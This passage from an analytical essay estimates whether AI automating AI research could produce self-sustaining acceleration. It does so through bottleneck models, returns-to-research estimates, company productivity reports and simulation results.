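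This is only weak evidence for the expectation that AI helps less with architecture. METR chose the speedrun because it has a clear score, steady progress and results that are easy to check, and warns that choosing tasks this way could make agents look more useful than they are in AI research generally. The study therefore shows that agents hit limits even on a task that suits them, but not how they would do on components that are hard to measure. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had no human partner and the starting code already included some AI-made improvements, and the study's two best models are now well behind the frontier.

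### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation of why agents start fast and then stall. They compare research to picking apples with a robot. The robot clears the low branches quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person can reach the whole tree slowly. If agents can reach a share h of all improvements, then

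share not yet found = h × e^(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1 − h) × e^(−rH·xH).

xH is the amount spent on people and xA the amount spent on agents, while rH and rA are the rates at which each finds improvements within its reach. The first term covers improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose h is 0.5, rA is 0.2 per $1,000 and rH is 0.02, so agents find the easy improvements ten times as fast for the money. A company should then spend on agents until the next dollar would achieve as much with people, which happens at

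xA = (1/rA) × ln[h(rA − rH) / ((1 − h)rH)] = 5 × ln 9 ≈ 11.

Agents find 44% of all the improvements with the first $11,000. People alone would have needed about $29,000 to find as many. With another $11,000, agents would find only another 5% of the total, while people would find 11%. The agents have raised the level of progress, but from then on people still find about 2% of the remaining improvements for each $1,000, as they would have without the agents.

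How much an agent can improve a program also depends on how much others have already improved it. In March 2026, an agent that Andrej Karpathy ran on his own small training program tried about 700 changes in two days. It kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. METR's agents found far less in the speedrun, perhaps because dozens of people and a few earlier AI systems had already found more of the easy improvements. For the same reason, a company can't double the improvement by running the same agent twice.

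In this picture, a component lags when most of its remaining improvements are out of reach. Cunningham and Shetty draw initial training as a tree with most of its fruit high up, because feedback there is slow and expensive, and elicitation as a tree with plenty of low fruit. They describe these drawings as very heuristic, and nobody seems to have measured how hard the remaining improvements are to reach in any component.

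Each new model can find improvements that were out of reach for the last one, so each release brings another burst of gains. Let f be the number of improvements that come within reach when a model's reach rises by one unit, and let b be the rise in the next model's reach from each improvement agents make. Progress sustains itself without human effort if f × b is above 1. At 0.8, each gain in reach is 80% of the one before, and all the later gains add up to only four times the first. At 1.2, each gain is larger than the last, as long as each further unit of reach brings in as many new improvements as before.

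Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can create new easy improvements for agents to make, but their model leaves this out. Muon, an optimiser that a human entrant developed for the speedrun in 2024, cut training time by 21%, and a new optimiser also brings new settings for agents to tune. With enough such discoveries, agents might keep contributing without ever making the hard improvements themselves, though the pace of progress would then depend on how quickly people made the discoveries.

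### Measurements inside AI companies

A speedrun covers only one task, but a company needs to know about all of its research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a list of more than 60 AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applies a scale based on this list to 378 categories of the company's work. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

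That is a very fast rise, but an average share doesn't show whether AI is relieving the tightest bottleneck. The share could have reached 26% even if Claude took over only the easiest quarter of the work. If shares of work matched shares of time, and everything Claude led became instantaneous while the rest took as long as before, then by Amdahl's law the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead.

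Other accounts suggest that the work left to people is mostly judgement and checking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes most of the code.

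Judgement may be improving as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of how well Claude chooses the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These are still smaller decisions than which project to pursue.

Results for longer and less structured work are more discouraging. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents perform poorly when the research question is open, though it does not settle whether such research limits the pace of progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch's work differs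 from training frontier models, but the result shows that models remain weak at practical work despite large gains on benchmarks.

METR formed a different impression when it investigated Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the investigation as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding deserves weight because METR saw more than other outsiders, but readers can't use it to work out which parts of research have sped up. A bottleneck may also stay hidden until faster work elsewhere exposes it, as happened with code review.

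### Apparent and real bottlenecks

In an online exchange about reports that AI makes most of a company's staff several times as productive, one participant argued that the company as a whole might hardly speed up. If only the tightest bottleneck becomes four times as wide, the next-tightest one limits the flow of work. People may also overestimate their own gains, because they think of the tasks that used to fill their day, which a new model now does quickly, and haven't yet noticed which tasks slow them down instead.

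Another participant replied that the way a company used to divide its time reflects what was worth doing given how long each task took then, and may not be what the work strictly requires. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time choosing experiments and half coding them. If coding becomes almost instant, Amdahl's law implies at most a doubling of speed. But the laboratory may have chosen so carefully only because each experiment took so long to code. It could now think less about each experiment, run more of them, and get more than twice as much done. However, if every experiment needs scarce compute, the laboratory must still choose as carefully as before.

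Past spending shows the weight of each activity in the CES function, but not σ. With equal weights, the ceiling on the gain from unlimited coding is four times as high at σ = 0.75 as at σ = 0.5. The two participants could therefore agree on every figure in the company's accounts and still disagree widely about the ceiling.

Estimates of what it would take to double overall progress differ even more. Anthropic suggested a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough.

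The share of work that AI leads has a similar problem. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that such measures don't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If Claude runs thousands of minor experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, its share of the work rises even though people still do everything they did before. A rise from 1% to 26% could therefore reflect new low-value work as well as the automation of old work.

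### Moving effort to the bottleneck

A company can assign people to work on a bottleneck. The economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, from papers around 2000, explains when this is profitable. In the theory, inventors choose which factor of production, such as skilled or unskilled labour, to make more productive. An invention that suits an abundant factor has more users, but one that suits a scarce factor helps produce goods that sell at a higher price. When σ is below 1, the price incentive is stronger, and inventors concentrate on the scarce factor. When σ is above 1, they favour the abundant one.

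Pass-through plays the role of price for components of algorithmic efficiency. If two processes' compute requirements add up and process 2 has become four times as efficient as process 1, a 1% improvement to process 1 raises overall efficiency by 0.8%, compared with 0.2% for process 2. A manager would therefore gain most by moving people to process 1, provided it is not much harder to improve. A low σ makes a bottleneck severe, but it also increases the gain from improving the lagging process.

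Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers working on two components, σ is below 1, each component's growth rate is proportional to the effort on it, and neither component gets harder to improve. Before AI helps, 50 people work on each. AI then multiplies research productivity on each component by some factor, and the laboratory moves people until both components grow at the same rate.

| AI's boost to research on A1 | AI's boost to research on A2 | People working on A1 | Overall growth, relative to no AI |
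|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10-fold | 91 | 1.82 |
| none | 20-fold | 95 | 1.90 |
| none | unlimited | 100 | 2.00 |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 83 | 3.33 |

Without the move, overall growth would eventually fall back to its old rate, because A1 would still have only 50 people. Moving people to A1 nearly doubles that rate. But once almost everyone works on A1, better AI for A2 adds little. Doubling the productivity of research on A1 raises growth from 1.82 to 3.33 times its old rate, while doubling AI's help with A2 raises it only to 1.90. If people working on the same component partly duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 0.5, moving people can raise growth by at most 41%.

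Redirecting a fixed staff therefore gives only a one-time gain, and sustained acceleration requires AI to keep getting better at the lagging part too. Companies can also direct their AI systems, for instance by training models on the skills that research lacks most. This may be hard, because training a model by trial and error requires a way to score its attempts. The expensive checks that limit agents' work on architecture could therefore also limit efforts to teach them that skill.

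Managers also have to recognise a bottleneck before they can move effort to it. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of high-quality training environments, in which models practise tasks. Their importance was not clear until they proved useful for improving models that reason at length. Moving effort works best on familiar bottlenecks, because an unfamiliar one can hold up progress for a while before anyone works on it.

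Records of how researchers spend their time would help test this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that AI companies track it as one of 14 metrics, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) includes a measure of it. If people are leaving low-level code for architecture, effort is moving as Acemoglu's theory predicts. To tell whether AI is loosening the bottleneck, a company would also have to measure whether architecture now improves faster per hour of human work, with experimental compute per person held fixed. The tests of research judgement come closest to measuring this, but they combine all kinds of experiments, so an improvement could come mainly from work where AI was already strong.

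## How strong is the feedback now?

Whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on which research tasks AI has taken over, on the return to research, r, and on how much each improvement in AI raises research effort. Economists' estimates of r for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. There is hardly any direct evidence on how research effort responds to better AI, but two papers from autumn 2026 combine the available evidence into rough estimates of the whole feedback loop.

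### Measuring the return to research

On a balanced growth path, efficiency grows r times as fast as research input, so analysts can estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Research input combines people and chips, which grow at different rates. If companies buy the cheapest mix of the two, its growth rate is the average of their growth rates, weighted by each one's share of research spending, as Cunningham and colleagues show. Ho and Whitfill apply this kind of average to OpenAI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. In logarithms, these rates are 0.85 and 1.3. With compute taking two-thirds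 of the budget, research input grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15,

or about 3.2-fold a year. They put the growth of efficiency at 1.1, or threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96.

Dividing the two rates works only near balanced growth, because efficiency takes time to respond when research speeds up. Suppose r is 1, λ is 0.5, and both research input and efficiency double every year. If research input then starts to triple every year, efficiency at first still only doubles, and the ratio drops from 1 to 0.63. A year later it has recovered only to 0.75. An analyst could conclude that ideas had suddenly become harder to find, when only the growth of research had changed.

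Such a change may be under way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this increase out of their calculation because outsiders don't know how much of research spending it represents, and the calculation's figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024. They consider balanced growth a reasonable description of the past but would not expect it to hold if AI began to accelerate its own development.

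### Published estimates

The table gives estimates from past data. The range for chess is a 95% interval, and those for vision and language models are 90% intervals.

| Field and measure of research input | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
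| Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – |

Tadepalli collects the first three figures. The chess estimate comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's survey of methods, and the next two come from Ho and Whitfill.

The two results for language models differ by a factor of two, probably because the number of papers grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Neither measure is satisfactory. Counting papers on language processing omits ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of linking a network's layers that came to language models from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's own staff and chips omits academic research, which the company also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate above 0.96. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency improvement and had to assume that progress was steady.

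Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They relied mainly on an earlier estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They also made a very rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, whose efficiency typically rose by 28% a year while the number of US programmers grew by about 7%. They allowed for gains that such data don't measure, including new capabilities and better use of finished models. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing.

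Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the same image-recognition figure and sets out its adjustments one by one.

| Adjustment | Return after it |
|---|---|
| None (image-recognition data) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Later training, prompting and supporting software improve too | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
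| Researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It is not comparable to Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 for computer vision, because it already allows for fixed compute and theirs does not. With labour's weight at one-third and σ at 1, allowing for fixed compute reduces Ho and Whitfill's figures to 0.42 for vision and 0.63 for language models. Forethought reduces its estimate only from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of growth in experimental compute.

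Two analyses with similar data on image recognition therefore give estimates on opposite sides of 1. Most of the difference comes from how much they add for capabilities and subtract for compute, and the image-recognition data can't determine either amount.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach. They work out how much better AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself, and then compare this with reports from AI companies. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

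- the return to research, r
- the elasticity of research effort to capabilities
- the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency.

They set r at 1, based on estimates that efficiency, staff and AI chips have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, ECI rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. If capability is defined as e^ECI, its elasticity with respect to efficiency is 4.5/ln 2, or about 6.5.

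With r at 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort. Each point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or 0.154, to the natural logarithm of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a 15% gain per point. The exact figure is nearly 17%, but the difference matters only when many points compound.

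Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

The threshold depends on r. It would be 8% at the r of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill found for language models, and 19% at the 0.83 for chess engines.

### What reported gains imply

Nobody has measured the effect of a single point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then shown a clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a roughly fourfold gain. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,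 or 9% per point.

At 9% per point, the three numbers multiply to 0.56, a little over half the value required for self-sustaining acceleration. This result is only approximate because the productivity gain and the 16 points come from different models.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only the gain in people's productivity, and labour is just one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3% per point.

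The table applies both versions of the calculation to other productivity gains. The range from 1.4 to 2 comes from an early 2026 METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite. Progress sustains itself if the loop strength is above 1.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if research gains as much as staff | Loop strength if labour's weight is one-third |
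|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 11.7-fold | 17% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Even if research sped up as much as staff reported, the gain would have needed to be nearly 12-fold to reach the threshold on average over this period. With a weight of one-third, staff would have needed to become about 1,600 times as productive.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more to research than it used to, just as the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the logarithmic gain from each point had risen in a straight line from zero, with the same fourfold total, the latest point would have added 0.173, which is twice the average and above the threshold of 0.154. The survey is therefore consistent with a loop that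 was too weak on average over the period but strong enough by its end. With labour's weight at one-third, the latest point would have added only 0.058, so this possibility depends on research speeding up almost as much as individual work.

Other company figures are harder to use. Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not mean proportionally more research. The 26% share of work that Claude led doesn't measure speed either. To compare either figure with the threshold, Anthropic would have to estimate how much longer the same research would have taken with an older model.

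Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using spending to estimate the response. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference implies that one extra ECI point is worth about 15–30% more inference compute. If 10% of research spending went to inference for AI researchers, a point would add 1.5–3% to research effort. At the higher value, inference would need at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at the lower value the entire budget would not be enough.

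This method probably underestimates the effect of large advances, because it treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of an old one. The study is also several model generations out of date, and AI companies don't publish how much they spend on inference for research.

### Estimating the two returns in Tadepalli's model

The 9% estimate describes how much AI has helped so far. Tadepalli's October 2026 calibration tests whether recent trends are fast enough to sustain an acceleration later, when AI does most of the research. The loop could therefore be too weak today and still pass this test. In the model, acceleration requires two returns to be above 1: the efficiency return, which concerns the supply of AI labour, and the capability return, which concerns the tasks only people can do.

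The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates these at 0.92 and 0.86 in logarithms, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling the loop needs.

The capability return requires an estimate of how fast the human-only share of research is shrinking. Anthropic's ratings of its own work would help, but the company published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The calculation has four steps:

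1. Rank research tasks by the time they take a skilled person, and assume that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
2. Weight the tasks by working hours, so that a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
3. Assume that the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). METR's data on how long people took over its test tasks give k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work.
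4. Multiply k by the growth of the horizon, counting only the part due to software. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this to software and the rest to compute.

With σ = 0.61, the capability return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Tadepalli reports 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At this pace, software progress alone would shrink the human-only share of the work by about 69% a year.

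The estimated return looks well above 1, but any two of the following three changes together would push it below 1. Fitting the tail to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, lowers k to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. Setting σ at 0 lowers the return to 1.3. Using the horizon's slower growth since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, lowers it to 2.3.

The estimate of k relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, so they resemble the work that AI already does well. They include almost no work like choosing what to study, where a researcher may need months to learn from a choice. If AI improves more slowly at such work, Tadepalli's method will overstate how fast the human-only share is shrinking.

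### Why 49% is not a forecast

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for six inputs and calculated both returns for each set. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of draws, and the capability return was above 1 in 85%.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The median capability return in the simulations was 2.01, below the central estimate of 3.45, because Tadepalli's ranges for k and σ extend further below the central values than above them. The efficiency return was still lower than the capability return in 80% of draws. This finding is more robust than the 49% figure because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above 1, but it could change if METR's tasks are a poor guide to research.

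Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations draw from ranges that span the published evidence, not from a forecaster's judgement of what is likely. A result near 50% is also unsurprising because the central estimate of the lower return is 1.07, so narrower or wider ranges around it would still put roughly half the draws on each side of 1.

The simulations also assume that the model is correct, including its omission of experimental compute. The staff growth rate covers the years since late 2022, but the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing one by the other is hard to justify if growth was not balanced.

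Tadepalli's central estimate counts only staff as research input, so it attributes to them progress that extra chips may have made possible. Including experimental compute would probably change this estimate most. If compute counts as two-thirds of the input, research input grew at 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return falls to 0.8. Only a third of that return would remain with compute fixed and σ at 1.

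Existing forecasts cover faster growth in effective compute from any source, including more chips, not just from feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI agents.

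### How fast efficiency is rising

The outcome in Tadepalli's simulations depends most on the growth rate of efficiency. Knowing it exactly would remove an expected 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. The remaining 31% comes from how the efficiency rate interacts with the other inputs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

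Published rates vary widely. The table divides each one by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff to show what the efficiency return would be if that published rate were right.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's best guess, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Inference compute for a fixed score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Initial training of language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
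| Computer vision | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the inference estimate half the weight and each of the three below it a sixth, and does not use Epoch AI's figure. Leaving out the gains that don't depend on scale would raise the central efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

The inference estimate comes from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with openly available models, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Their estimate is the closest match to Tadepalli's model, where efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But it covers few models over a short period, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Unadjusted prices for a fixed capability have fallen by factors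 of 9 to 900 a year. Those declines also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and companies spending more on training to make small models better.

The older estimate for language models, usually rounded to threefold a year, covers initial training from 2012 to 2023. Replacing it with a newer guess of tenfold from Anson Ho, who led that work, would roughly double estimates of r, because growth rates enter the formula as logarithms and ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. Ho himself writes that the increase should be several-fold. Doubling r would lower Cunningham and colleagues' threshold from 15% to about 7% per ECI point. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for acceleration, but the 3% estimate, which allows for labour's limited weight, would not.

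The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak, as Ho acknowledges. One method tracks how much compute successive models need to reach the same score. It can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, and performed about as well. If that happened every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

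Statistical models of many systems avoid this problem but need strong assumptions. Ho's own 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. There are also hardly any public data on the compute used in later training, where much recent progress has happened.

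Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better data probably explain part of the gain. One example is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

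Part of that saving comes from not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also needs a more capable model to copy, so it does little to improve the best models. Feedback at the frontier requires other kinds of gains, such as better practice tasks.

Scale dependence may account for another large part. The 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach's team found to be independent of scale amounts to only about 9% a year. If efficiency kept growing at that pace with compute fixed, the efficiency return would be 0.10, which is too low for an explosion.

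But 9% a year is too low even for a world without compute growth. It leaves out the switch to transformers, which would have helped a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Scale dependence alone also can't explain why capabilities improved in the year before Ho wrote, when training compute grew little. The right rate for fixed compute probably lies between the 9% remainder and the rates measured while compute was growing. That range includes efficiency returns above and below 1.

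Ho does not rule out a software-driven explosion, but he now thinks one is less likely than he used to, because the compute bottleneck outweighs the higher estimate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues say the most useful new data on efficiency would be the training compute of models released since 2024. AI companies have these figures, but outsiders mostly have to guess them.
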